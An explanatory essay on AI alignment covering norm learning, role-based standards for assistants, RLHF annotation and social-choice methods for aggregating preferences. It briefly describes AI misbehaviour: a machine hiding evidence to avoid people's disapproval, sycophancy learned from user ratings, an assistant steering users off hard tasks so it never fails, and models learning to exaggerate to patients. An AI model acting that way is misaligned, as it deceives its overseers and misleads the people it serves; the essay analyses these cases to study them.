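The employee's $40 penalty comes from outside the contract, because it depends on what the vase costs and whether a court would make her pay. A robot has no wages to lose and doesn't care about its reputation, so its designer has to choose λ. If the designer sets λ at 5, the robot will always break the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that penalties imposed from outside "seem difficult to transpose to the AI context".

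"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" suggests imitating guilt and shame. People avoid many wrongs that nobody would punish, and Adam Smith explained this by saying that we judge ourselves through the eyes of an imagined "impartial spectator". A designer could build a rough equivalent by making the machine lose reward whenever it predicts that people would judge its action wrongful. The designer can get this penalty wrong too, since it is part of the reward function, but one general penalty is easier to write than a list of everything the machine must not break.

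A machine with such a penalty might also learn to avoid being caught. If people can condemn only what they find out about, hiding the pieces of the vase lowers the predicted disapproval as effectively as going round the vase. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, address this by distinguishing normative competence from normative compliance. Competence is the ability to detect social sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them and adjust. Compliance means keeping to the community's standards even when a violation would probably go unpunished. A robot that hides the pieces may be competent but isn't compliant. They propose to measure compliance by how many more punishable actions, whether or not anybody punishes them, an agent takes than it would if it followed the community's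 established pattern of behaviour.

Sanctions can affect some AI agents even without artificial guilt. If an agent buys goods for a retailer and cheats its suppliers, they may stop dealing with it, and it will then do worse at its task. The agent therefore has a reason to follow norms only where breaking them would lose the retailer business.

Norms have gaps too. Hadfield and colleagues imagine an elected official urging the buying agent to drop a supplier who opposed his re-election. Custom and law may not clearly settle whether the agent should comply. People take such questions to lawyers and courts, so the essay proposes new institutions that AI agents could consult while they work, such as a citizens' jury or a system that predicts what the jury would decide.

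Some researchers use "normative competence" to mean something closer to moral reasoning. The MINT Research Lab's *lab overview* defines it by whether a model notices what matters, connects it to reasons, reaches a justified verdict and makes coherent judgments. A model could do all this and still fail to predict what a particular community will punish, and it might also recognise that the community is wrong.

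### Can current systems learn a community's norms?

Language models learn from human writing that movers should go round vases, so the original example is less of a challenge than in 2018. In the talk *Alignment is social* (2025), Hadfield argued that this kind of fixed knowledge isn't enough, because societies keep changing their norms. Developers recognise part of the problem. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) quotes Anthropic's constitution for its AI models, in which the company accepts that rules "fail to anticipate every situation" and relies on judgment for the rest.

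In *Reading the Room* (2026), Wynn, Satija and colleagues, including Hadfield, tested whether language models can learn norms that they couldn't already know. A newcomer, played by a small model, tried to answer difficult exam questions with help from two established members of a group. The group followed one of 48 arbitrary norms, such as replacing "because" with "brimble". The researchers never told the newcomer the norm, and if the newcomer broke it, the others replied only "No response."

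Giving the newcomer a record of earlier conversations didn't help much, even with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet. The newcomer followed norms much more often when a second model studied the group's messages and edited the newcomer's replies to fit. But when the established members also had personal habits that nobody enforced, the system copied those too, and the versions that followed the norm best copied the most habits.

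Wynn and colleagues then made copying a disadvantage by limiting replies to 200 words and giving the established members habits such as writing a sonnet before answering. Children copy fewer pointless actions when copying puts them at a disadvantage. Most of the AI systems kept copying, and their accuracy and norm-following fell steeply. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had worried that a robot among the Awá would leave out the smoked feathers because they serve no practical purpose. These systems would be more likely to smoke the feathers, but also to copy the bright ones used by the man everyone mocks.

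The experiments used only one set of exam questions and one newcomer at a time, in groups whose norms never changed. They also tested only norms with no practical purpose, so they don't show how well the same systems would learn an unfamiliar rule that protects people from harm.

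## What would it mean to align an assistant to the standards of its role?

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted machines to learn the norms of a whole community. Tan and colleagues propose a narrower target. They think an AI system should meet the standards that go with its job, such as driving or tutoring, and that a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. They posted the paper online in August 2024, and *Philosophical Studies* published it that November. They describe it as a critical review and a research agenda, and don't claim a decisive argument for any one thesis.

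### From preferences to roles

Their argument can be set out in six steps.

1. People construct their preferences from reasons and values. Ann prefers bran cereal to a doughnut because it is healthier.
2. Preferences vary with context, time and company. Ann may want the doughnut on holiday, go off cereal in her forties, or order whatever her friends are having.
3. When her preferences conflict, or she has none, they can't determine by themselves what an assistant should do.
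4. Her preferences are therefore evidence about what the assistant should aim at, and are not the aim itself.
5. The aim has to come from a standard for how to help someone whose preferences are like this.
6. The right standard depends on the system's role.

On the role-based view, an assistant's role determines how much weight it should give a person's preferences. A waiter should bring what a customer ordered, even if he doesn't know why she ordered it. The role-based view can explain this, because following orders is most of what makes a good waiter. A good doctor doesn't follow orders in the same way when a patient with a cold asks for antibiotics.

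Tan and colleagues consider a simpler way to handle social influence, which is to let one person's utility function give weight to other people's. This works for a parent who wants her child to do well. But it would represent a woman who asks for little because her family expects it in the same way as the parent, without distinguishing healthy influence from oppressive influence.

The sixth step doesn't follow from the first four. Someone could accept those and still want the assistant to aim at Ann's well-being, or at what she would want if she knew more. Tan and colleagues think informed preferences are only a partial answer, because people also change their values by taking up a new way of life, and they weren't misinformed before the change. They argue for roles mainly on practical grounds, because a role is narrow enough for people to describe what doing it well involves.

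### What the proposal owes to earlier work

The philosopher Iason Gabriel had already argued against using preferences as the target of alignment. His paper *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) compared six things an AI system could align with.

| Target | What the system does | Gabriel's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person literally tells it to do | King Midas got exactly what he asked for |
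| Expressed intentions | What she means by her instructions | She may intend something foolish or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | She may prefer things that are bad for her or for others |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | A rational, informed person can still want to do harm |
| Interests | What is objectively best for her | Stealing may be in her interest |
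| Values | What it morally ought to do, as a person or society defines it | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

Gabriel puts the original assistance game in the third row, and *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) names Russell as a supporter of aligning AI with preferences. Gabriel adds that some preferences are about how other people live, such as their private sexual behaviour, and he shares Sen's worry about adaptive preferences. He favours the last row, despite its difficulties, because principles can combine the other targets. A principle could, for example, let Ann direct her assistant as she likes unless that would harm someone else. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) later asked Gabriel's question about assistants in particular, and whether an assistant should consider anyone besides its user.

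Tan and colleagues agree with much of this but find "what it morally ought to do" hard to turn into something a developer could build. Roles make the task smaller, because a translator can know to translate the whole letter without having a complete moral theory.

The idea that standards vary with the job comes mostly from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022), who argue in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* that no single standard applies to all speech. A weather report should be true. Speakers should keep their promises, so a chatbot that can't help with a broken bicycle shouldn't promise to. In scientific discussion, speakers should be accurate and shouldn't present opinions as facts. Public debate requires civility. Stories should be original but mostly don't need to be true, so "The moon is made of cheese" may be a good line in a bedtime story but a bad one in an astronomy lesson.

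A kind of conversation isn't quite the same as a role. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that many conversations mix kinds, as political satire does. One assistant may also tell Mia a story and check her homework within a few minutes. A general-purpose assistant therefore needs a broader standard for working out which narrower ones apply.

### What annotators judge

Tan and colleagues argue that RLHF already works roughly as they recommend, although developers describe it as matching human preferences. Annotators, the people who compare outputs, usually answer a question such as which reply follows the instructions better or is less harmful. Tan and colleagues call the answer a goodness-of-a-kind judgment because it rates something as a thing of its type, as when someone judges a knife to be a good knife without wanting one.

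Suppose Ann, an annotator, compares two replies to a request for a vegan recipe, a dull lentil stew and an excellent beef casserole. She would much rather cook the casserole, but she marks the stew as better because the user asked for something vegan. A robot that took this choice as a sign of her tastes would be wrong about Ann, but a reward model trained on it would still learn something true about replies to people who want vegan recipes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make the same point in a footnote, saying that a system built to summarise texts produces good speech if its summaries are accurate.

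This reinterpretation doesn't change the mathematics of RLHF, since the reward model fits the same choices either way, but it changes what counts as a mistake. Suppose annotators keep marking flattering replies as more helpful than accurate ones. If the target is their preferences, the reward model should reward flattery, but if the target is helpfulness, the annotators have made an error, and the developer should improve the instructions or find annotators who know the subject.

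Annotators do make such errors. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, cite evidence that people reward agreement more consistently than correction, and that non-expert annotators judge by fluency, confidence and length. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) objects that RLHF treats all feedback alike, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a passing preference. Tan and colleagues are right about the question developers ask, but annotators' answers reflect both their judgment and what they like.

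Their account also fits some kinds of feedback better than others. A paid annotator with written instructions is at least trying to apply a standard, while a ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs-up may simply be pleased. OpenAI thought such ratings had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic in April 2025.

On this rereading, Ann's judgment about the recipe helps an assistant answer one sort of request, but it contains almost no information about what the user should eat this year or whether being vegan suits her. Tan and colleagues conclude that a reward model can guide an assistant within a context but doesn't represent what someone wants across contexts over a long period.

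### Four marks of a good assistant

Tan and colleagues suggest four standards for an assistant that helps one person with many tasks over a long time. They don't consider the list final, because they think society should decide on it collectively.

- **Uncertainty about the person.** The assistant doesn't assume that it knows what she wants, or that her preferences in one setting carry over to another.
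- **Restraint in hard choices.** When neither option seems better, it helps her to understand both and doesn't pretend to know which is best.
- **Respect for her values and their growth.** It recognises that her values can matter more than a passing request. It lets those values change, without manipulating them or holding them still.
- **Regard for others.** It may try to talk her out of acting in anger, and it may refuse to harm somebody directly.

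Suppose Ann has job offers from a law firm and a philosophy department, and her friend Ben is next on the department's list. At midnight, after an argument with Ben, she tells her assistant to turn down the philosophy job and to warn the department that Ben faked his references, which she knows is false.

A good assistant would check with her before turning the job down. She may be unable to get the offer back, and a message sent after an argument is weak evidence of a settled decision. She has always taken the best-paid freelance work, but that doesn't show she wants the best-paid career. If she asked which job to take, the assistant could go through the hours, the pay and the prospects, and leave the decision to her. If she has come to care more about money than she did as a student, the assistant wouldn't hold her to her old ambition. It wouldn't send the accusation, and if she still wanted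 the law job in the morning, it would write a polite refusal that doesn't mention Ben.

A machine that maximised Ann's satisfaction at midnight would send both messages. The robot in an assistance game would do better. Suppose it thinks the two utility functions from the earlier example are equally likely to be Ann's. Law with an extra $1,000 is worth 12.1 on the first and 8.1 on the second, and philosophy is worth 8 and 12. Law therefore has the higher expected utility, at 10.1 compared with 10 for philosophy. If the robot could find out which function was hers, it would choose an option worth 12.1 or 12, for an average of 12.05. Asking her would raise expected utility by 1.95, so the robot asks unless interrupting her would reduce it by more than that.

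Now suppose the robot has watched Ann for a year and is 95% confident in the first function. Law has an expected value of 11.9, and asking would raise this only to about 12.1. If interrupting her reduces the value by 0.5, the robot turns down the philosophy job without asking. Its only reason to ask was to improve its estimate, which is now good enough. A good assistant would still ask, because the choice is Ann's even if the assistant can predict it.

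The two approaches also treat Ben differently. If revenge is worth 3 points to Ann tonight and the robot serves only her, it sends the accusation. If its designers also counted Ben's reward, a large enough gain for Ann would still outweigh the harm to him. Tan and colleagues treat regard for others as a constraint on how the assistant helps Ann, so it isn't weighed against her satisfaction.

Roles also help distinguish Bob's case from Diana's by supplying information missing from their identical reward numbers. Urging tired clients to exercise is part of a personal trainer's job, but people would not want a video recommender's job to include converting viewers to conspiracy theories. This answer depends on the role having good standards. If a company defines a good recommender as one that keeps people watching, Bob's conversion might meet the standard.

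### Are the standards too vague?

It is hard to say what respecting people's values requires of an assistant. When Alice asks for a burger during her diet, it could mean ordering the burger, reminding her of the diet or refusing. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticizes Gabriel's definition of values as too vague to put into practice. It proposes defining a value as a criterion that someone uses to make choices and doesn't treat merely as a means to something else. A criterion such as "notice whether she wants advice or sympathy" is easier to check than an instruction to be supportive.

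Tan and colleagues reply that their principles would once have been too vague to build into a machine, but that developers can now train language models on people's judgments about good assistance. One method is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles and then trains on the revisions. This is a good reply for everyday cases, because people also learn to be good colleagues mostly from examples, and few could define what a good colleague is.

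Unusual cases are harder, because there are fewer examples to learn from. Writing in 2024, Tan and colleagues doubted that models could learn reliable moral reasoning just by imitating people or criticising themselves. They suggest combining language models with formal systems of argument, which compute which arguments survive once all the objections are in. Alice's case can be written this way:

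- Argument A: she has asked for a burger, so the assistant should order it.
- Argument B: she told the assistant to refuse such requests, so A fails.
- Argument C: she has since given up the diet, so B fails.

If nothing defeats C, B falls and A is restored. If C is false, B stands and the assistant should refuse. The system keeps the reasoning consistent and lets people inspect it, but it can't establish whether Alice has given up her diet.

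### Do the old problems return inside the role?

Tan and colleagues accept that a good assistant still has to learn what Ann wants, and they treat this as a separate task from learning how to help her. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to the first task. It also applies to the second, because annotators' choices are behaviour too. When an annotator marks the lentil stew as better, her choices alone don't show whether she is trying to pick the best reply or the worst. Developers have to assume that annotators are trying to answer the question. This assumption is much safer than a detailed theory of Ann's biases, but it doesn't come from the data.

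Incentives to steer people can also return. Tan and colleagues suggest that designers might remove them by giving the assistant no preference between contexts. A critic of the preprint found a loophole in this. Suppose an assistant is helping someone fix a fault in a program. It prefers fixing the fault to failing, but has no preference between either result and moving the user on to another task. It can fix 90% of faults, and at present it moves users on half the time, whatever the fault.

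| | Fixes the fault | Fails | Moves the user on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves users on at random | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Looks at the fault first | 50% | 0% | 50% |

In the second row, the assistant moves the user to the other task whenever it finds that it can't fix the fault, and in four-ninths of the other cases. It moves users exactly as often as before, but it never fails. This is an improvement by its own preferences, although it never came to prefer the other task. But it now steers people away from their problem whenever the problem is too hard for it. The assistant must be able to commit to the plan in advance, which a capable system could probably do. A gap in its preferences therefore doesn't replace an explicit standard that the user chooses what to work on.

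The third mark, letting values grow, has a difficulty of its own, because an assistant that models someone's values closely may slow down changes in them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, which the Google DeepMind researchers Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero published in July 2026, includes a simple model of this. Franklin also co-wrote the 2024 proposal. At each step, the assistant's picture of the user's values, *M*, moves part of the way towards her actual values, *V*. Her values also move part of the way towards the assistant's picture, because she relies on it:

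$$M_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)M_t + \lambda V_t, \qquad \Delta V_{\text{AI}} = \alpha(M_t - V_t)$$

Here λ is how fast the assistant learns and α is how strongly it influences Ann. Suppose everything else in her life pushes her values in one direction by one unit a month. The assistant's estimate of her values lags behind them, and the gap settles at 1/(α + λ) units. Her values then change by only λ/(α + λ) units a month. If α and λ are both 0.1, the gap is five units and her values change at half the speed they otherwise would. If λ is 0.9 and α is still 0.1, they change at 90% of the speed they otherwise would.

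Tomašev and colleagues conclude that a fixed alignment strength can lock in values that no longer suit people's circumstances. Ann might not notice, because in their model people use an assistant more the better it matches them, even when both have failed to keep up with changes in the world. But the researchers assume that people drift towards their assistant's idea of them, so the model shows only what would follow if that were true.

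### Bad standards and unwanted help

Some roles have bad standards. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that in caste-based or patriarchal societies, civility may require some people to humble themselves in front of others. They think designers should look past such conventions to the purpose of civility, which is to show respect and consideration, and they say existing norms need criticism as well as study.

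Kazeev and Phan make the related objection that if local practice sets the standard, a good assistant would help arrange bribes in places where bribery is an ordinary way to get things done. Like Tan and colleagues, they reject preferences as the target, but they want fixed minimum standards for every role. In their view, the system's objective should be competence, meaning that it solves the user's problem, but only by accurate, honest and lawful means. It could write Ann a persuasive job application but couldn't invent a reference for her.

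This rules out the bribe and the lie about Ben. It also shifts part of the dispute to what the floor should include. Kazeev and Phan use "lawfulness" to mean that rules apply predictably and to everyone. They don't claim that every law is just, and they treat unjust laws as a separate problem.

An assistant with high standards could also be overbearing. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which cites Tan and colleagues, holds that the standards of a role may sometimes override people's preferences in order to support them better. Kazeev and Phan point out that this can lead to dishonesty. Patients are more likely to keep up a treatment if they have exaggerated confidence in it, so an assistant trained on health outcomes would learn to exaggerate. Kazeev and Phan therefore make honesty a constraint, so that no benefit to the patient can justify a lie.

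An honest assistant can still nag or refuse. Tan and colleagues' second mark protects Ann when she faces a hard choice, but their third lets her values take priority over her requests, and the assistant has to judge which situation it is in. Roles offer a partial solution. If Alice uses a general assistant, it might mention her diet once and then order the burger. If she has signed up for a strict diet coach, it might refuse. She decides how much interference she wants by choosing which assistant to use. This works only if she has a real choice of assistants and can leave the coach whenever she wants.

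### Are standards just preferences about conduct?

A supporter of assistance games could accept the argument so far and say that it supports their view. People want assistants to be honest, to let them make their own big decisions and to avoid harming others. These are preferences about how an assistant behaves, so a utility function over whole courses of events can include them. Ann might give a low score to any course of events in which a machine chooses her career, even if it chooses well.

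This is mathematically correct, as is Carroll and colleagues' result about changing preferences. But the function only records a choice about how to score histories and doesn't help anyone make that choice. Tan and colleagues object that expected utility theory covers how to act on preferences but not which preferences are acceptable.

It also matters whose preferences these are. At midnight Ann wants the accusation sent, and she may not care in general whether assistants are honest with philosophy departments. Ben, the department and others who might end up in their position want that honesty. Once their wishes count, the assistant is no longer just satisfying the preferences of the person it serves, and its designers need a way to combine many people's wishes.

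Another test is to imagine that everyone came to like flattery. Flattery would then be part of good assistance if standards are only preferences, but everyone could be mistaken if standards are something more. Tan and colleagues can't simply take the second view, because they base standards on what people would fairly agree to, and people might fairly agree to be flattered. But unlike those who reduce standards to preferences, they require people to give each other reasons before a standard counts. Annotators who reward flattery by reflex haven't done that, and many probably wouldn't defend it if asked.

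### What others have taken up

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) supports the first step of the proposal by examining attempts to repair preferences. Economists sometimes disregard choices that people make under addiction, for example, and others try to correct preferences for bias. *Full-Stack Alignment* argues that each repair relies on ideas about what is good for people that don't come from the preferences themselves. It favours richer models of value, such as models of how people reason about fair agreements.

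Constitutional AI and the documents that developers write to govern their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, resemble role standards because they describe how an assistant should behave, not what any particular user wants. But the resemblance isn't evidence that Tan and colleagues influenced them. Constitutional AI dates from 2022, and Tan and colleagues cite it as a step that developers had already taken towards making principles the target. Their paper partly describes what some developers were already doing and gives a reason to stop calling it preference matching. They also ask that the people a standard affects agree to it, which a company can't achieve by publishing a document.

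## Who decides the standards when people disagree?

Tan and colleagues want the people affected by a standard to agree to it, but those people often disagree. The preferentist answer is to combine everyone's preferences and have the AI system satisfy the result. Its main theoretical support is a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955.

### Harsanyi's theorem

As Tan and colleagues set it out, the theorem needs four assumptions:

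- Each person's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory, so a utility function represents them.
- The AI system's preferences obey the same axioms.
- If everyone prefers one prospect to another, so does the system.
- Everyone has the same beliefs about how likely each outcome is.

It follows that the system's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individual ones, with weights that don't depend on the outcome *x*:

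$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

An example with gambles shows why other formulas fail. Suppose Ann and Ben share an assistant. One outcome is worth 10 to Ann and 0 to Ben, a second is worth 0 to Ann and 10 to Ben, and a third is worth 4 to each. A coin flip between the first two is worth 5 to each, so both prefer it to the third outcome. A system that scored outcomes by how well the worse-off person does would value the coin flip at 0 and the third outcome at 4, so it would choose the third outcome even though both prefer the coin flip. A system that adds their utilities values the coin flip at 10 and the third outcome at 8, so it flips the coin.

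The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because a risk-neutral person who didn't know whose life they would have should give each life the same probability. But multiplying all of Ann's utilities by ten leaves her preferences unchanged and gives her ten times the influence. Equal weights therefore mean little until everyone's utilities are on a common scale.

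Adding people's utility functions also requires demanding assumptions. People with incomplete preferences have no utility function to add. If Ann and Ben disagree about who will win a match, both may want to bet on it, although only one can gain. They both want the bet because they disagree about the facts, so their agreement is a poor reason for the system to favour it.

### When one robot serves several people

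*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang, Hadfield-Menell and Russell, 2020) extends the assistance game to several people. The robot tries to maximise a combination of everyone's rewards, such as their sum, while each person tries to maximise only her own. A person can therefore gain by misleading the robot about what she wants, whereas in the original game the human gains by teaching it.

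Suppose a robot sets an office thermostat to the average of what two people seem to want. Ann likes 22 degrees and Ben likes 18. If Ben is honest, Ann can get 22 by behaving as though she wants 26. To get 18, Ben would then have to behave as though he wants 10.

Fickinger and colleagues found similar incentives in a simulation in which two people showed a robot what they liked by moving around a small grid. The second person did best by taking the route she really preferred when their tastes overlapped, but did better with a misleading route when their tastes had nothing in common.

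A better formula for averaging people's preferences won't solve this problem. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that, in a group decision, somebody's best strategy will sometimes depend on what the others do, unless the procedure lets one person decide or allows only two outcomes. Procedures that use chance do little better.

Later in 2020, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues proposed, in a second paper with the main title *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, that robots learn from behaviour that has consequences for the person doing it. If the robot learns from the temperature Ann keeps in her own room, she has to sit in 26 degrees to mislead it. The researchers contrast this with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Within a day, pranksters taught it to post racist remarks, with no consequences for themselves.

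A three-person vote shows how the remedy for strategic voting works. Ann values three options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The other two people have voted for her second and third choices, and ties are broken at random. An honest vote creates a three-way tie worth 1/3 to her on average, while a vote for her second choice gives her 0.4, so she votes strategically. Suppose she also receives, one time, the option she votes for before the robot acts. An honest vote is then worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and a strategic vote 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.80, so she votes honestly. Across all the preferences a voter could have in this setting, the share for which strategic voting can help falls from a third to a ninth.

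If the consequences of her own behaviour matter enough to her, she never gains by misleading the robot. In the second paper's simulation, however, those consequences had to matter about 100 times as much as the robot's later actions. That is unrealistic for a robot that will run the office for years after a week of demonstrations, and even less realistic for a chatbot, since clicking thumbs-down does the user no harm.

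Even honest demonstrations leave out much of what people prefer. If one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle option has the highest total, but neither person will demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore suggest that the robot carry out each of a person's choices only the first time she makes it, so that she works her way down her list. This reveals her ranking but not how much more she likes one option than the next. In the worst case, the best possible total exceeds the robot's by a factor that grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of options.

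### What pooled comparisons lose

RLHF usually pools comparisons from many annotators, which also hides how much each of them cares. Suppose 100 people compare replies A and B. Sixty would gain 1 from A and nothing from B, and forty would gain 10 from B and nothing from A. They choose A 60% of the time, so the reward model scores A higher, although A's total benefit is 60 and B's is 400. If the forty gained only 0.1 each, B's total would be 4 and A would be the better choice, but the comparisons would be the same, so collecting more of them wouldn't show which reply has the greater total benefit.

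Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that no method relying only on people's comparisons between options can always rank those options by average benefit. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on users' feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which slightly benefits most users but seriously harms the few who need the money.

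They also proved that standard preference learning ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda score is the average probability that an annotator prefers it to another option. This ranking matches average benefit when people's disagreements resemble random noise affecting every option equally, but it can fail to do so when a minority cares far more than the majority. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that the result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any reply any score. Real reward models can depart from the Borda ranking.

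An AI model can end up using the Borda count, a voting rule, without anyone at the company choosing it, and the choice of rule matters. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 23 people rank three options.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
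| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

With three options, the Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second. It elects C with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest of these majorities, A over B, and elects B. Many developers instead record only the majority's choice for each pair of replies. Halpern and colleagues say that this leads to Copeland's rule, which counts how many of these pairwise contests each option wins. Here each option wins one, so all three tie.

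Near-duplicates can also change the result of a Borda count. Suppose the 100 annotators also see B2, a slightly worse wording of B. The sixty now rank A, B, B2 and the forty rank B, B2, A. A gets 120 points and B gets 140, so B wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The winner happens to be the reply with the greater total benefit, but a duplicate of A would have raised A's score in the same way. Language models produce many wordings of the same answer, so this can easily happen by accident.

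Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each reply a range of scores instead of a single score. They tested it on a dataset in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, without telling the model which were which. In one version, the replies explained 53% of the variation in scores for the combined data, compared with 89% for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone. The drop shows that the combined data contains a hidden disagreement.

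The researchers then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply to a safe one in 25% of cases. When they judged each reply by a score near the bottom of its range, that share fell to 20% with one version of their method and 13% with the other. The models' accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68% to 66%.

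The method is useful for finding disagreement, but it doesn't measure how much the people on each side stand to gain, because it uses the same comparisons as before. Judging a reply by its lowest scores also gives whoever likes it least something close to a veto. That is sensible for instructions that could hurt someone, but it could let a few people block an answer that many others need.

Developers could ask for ratings instead, but people can exaggerate them. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two evaluators rate a reply 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3. If the third reports 0, the average falls from 5 to 4, closer to what she wants. The median would stay at 6 either way, so she would gain nothing by exaggerating. But the median ignores how strongly people feel. In the example with 100 annotators, the median benefit is 1 from A and 0 from B, so A wins again.

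### Agreeing on standards

Tan and colleagues want to stop treating combined preferences as the target. Their alternative is broadly contractualist, meaning that a standard is justified by fair agreement among the people it affects. Tan Zhi-Xuan, the lead author, had proposed this approach in 2022. People would negotiate standards for each kind of AI system, such as rules of the road for driverless cars, without having to agree on how to rank every possible outcome.

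If developers ask users whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, most may say yes. Adding up the users' answers leaves out the copyright holders, and even if the developers included them, the users' enjoyment could outweigh the copyright holders' losses. A contractualist can give the copyright holders a veto, on the grounds that they could reasonably reject a rule that let others copy their work.

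Tan and colleagues argue that this approach is more tractable than aggregating preferences. To satisfy humanity's combined preferences, a planner would have to learn what billions of people want and then work out the best use of the world's resources. Computer scientists have proved that no algorithm can solve some problems of planning under uncertainty. A car that follows traffic rules has a much smaller task. This is a strong argument against a single machine that plans for everyone, but a weaker one against aggregation in general, because RLHF is a practical, if crude, way to aggregate people's choices. Working out what everyone would agree to under ideal conditions is also hard, so the fair comparison is between practical versions of both approaches.

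Tan and colleagues also argue from incentives. An organisation able to build an impartial planner would answer to investors or to one country's government, so it would have little reason to serve everybody equally. Standards depend less on goodwill, because self-interested parties can gain from them. For example, a carmaker can accept traffic rules because its own customers are safer when other cars follow them.

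However, Gibbard's theorem also applies to negotiation, because it covers any procedure for choosing among three or more outcomes. A company can exaggerate the cost of a safety test just as Ann exaggerates her wish for a warm office. Contractualists ask people to justify their demands to each other, which may expose some exaggerations but doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate.

Pluralists argue that people who disagree about what makes a life good can still agree that a tutor shouldn't lie, and that different systems can follow different standards. This works well when a system barely affects outsiders, but some standards have to impose a trade-off on everyone. For example, a speed limit for driverless cars near schools trades journey times against children's safety, even if nobody writes it as a utility function.

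### When agreement fails or leaves people out

People may not reach an agreement, or may reach one that excludes those it affects. Tan and colleagues reply that failing to agree often does little harm, because people can use separate systems when these don't affect anyone else. They concede that disagreement is more dangerous when a system seriously harms others, but hope that people will at least agree on minimal safety standards. They also point out that aggregating preferences requires agreement too, since somebody has to decide how to compare and weight them.

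Their other reply is that an AI system can follow the standards people would agree to if they could negotiate. This helps when negotiation is too slow or an existing agreement has a gap. But in 1973 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to a similar argument on the grounds that a hypothetical contract isn't a contract at all. If Ben never agreed to a rule, the claim that he would have agreed can't bind him as a promise would, though it can still give him a reason to accept the rule if the claim is true.

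To know whether it is true, designers need a model of what Ben wants, which brings back the difficulty of learning preferences from behaviour. They also have to decide what position he would bargain from. Suppose a company and the residents of a town can share 10 units of benefit if they agree on a standard. Without an agreement, the company gets 6 and the residents get nothing. If they split the gain of 4 equally, the company ends up with 8 and the residents with 2. If both had started from nothing, an equal split would give them 5 each. Tan and colleagues require a fair starting position for this reason, but people can disagree about which one is fair.

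Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling address the problem of exclusion in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), which describes alignment as the fair treatment of claims. On their view, AI systems should follow principles that come from a fair process and can be justified to the people the systems affect. The residents would have a claim because the system affects them, even if they had nothing to offer the company. This is a better account of why the residents matter, but people can still disagree about which processes are fair.

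### Keeping aggregation but widening it

Conitzer and colleagues, who include Russell, see faults in pooled comparisons but still want developers to aggregate people's judgments. They want developers to choose the method openly, using social choice theory, which studies how groups can make decisions from their members' views. Their paper grew out of a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley.

In one of their proposals, a jury ranks the same set of replies, and a voting rule chosen by the developers merges the rankings before the reward model trains on them. In another, developers train a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate a reply, simulate ratings from a representative sample of everyone the system affects, and combine those ratings. This could correct for the college chatbot's wealthy customers, but it would depend on predictions about people who may never have been asked,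 and on a way to compare one person's ratings with another's.

They would also have developers aggregate more kinds of input. Citizens' assemblies could provide the feedback, and people could comment on whole conversations or propose principles. Developers could even treat each principle as a voter, ranking the replies once by honesty and once by kindness, for example. If people disagreed deeply, each group could have its own system, though the systems might conflict, and a national government may need a single one for everybody.

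Social choice theory offers no perfect rule for combining people's preferences. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that if a rule turns every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, and respects unanimous preferences, then either one person dictates the result or the group's ranking of two options can depend on how people rank a third. Developers therefore have to decide which faults they can accept.

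This position is closer to contractualism than it first appears. People can vote on standards as well as on replies, and Tan and colleagues list social choice among the ideas a contractualist system would need. The two positions still differ over people who lose a vote, because a voting rule can be fair to them overall and still produce a standard they could reasonably reject. But if contractualists let every such objection block a standard, they may end up with very few standards. Otherwise, they need a rule for deciding which objections count.

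### Simulating the bargain

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, ask how a machine could apply contractualism with limited time and information. In their formal version, the ideal agreement maximises the product of everyone's gains compared with not cooperating. Gains of 4 and 4 have a smaller sum than gains of 9 and 1 but a larger product, so this measure favours the more equal arrangement.

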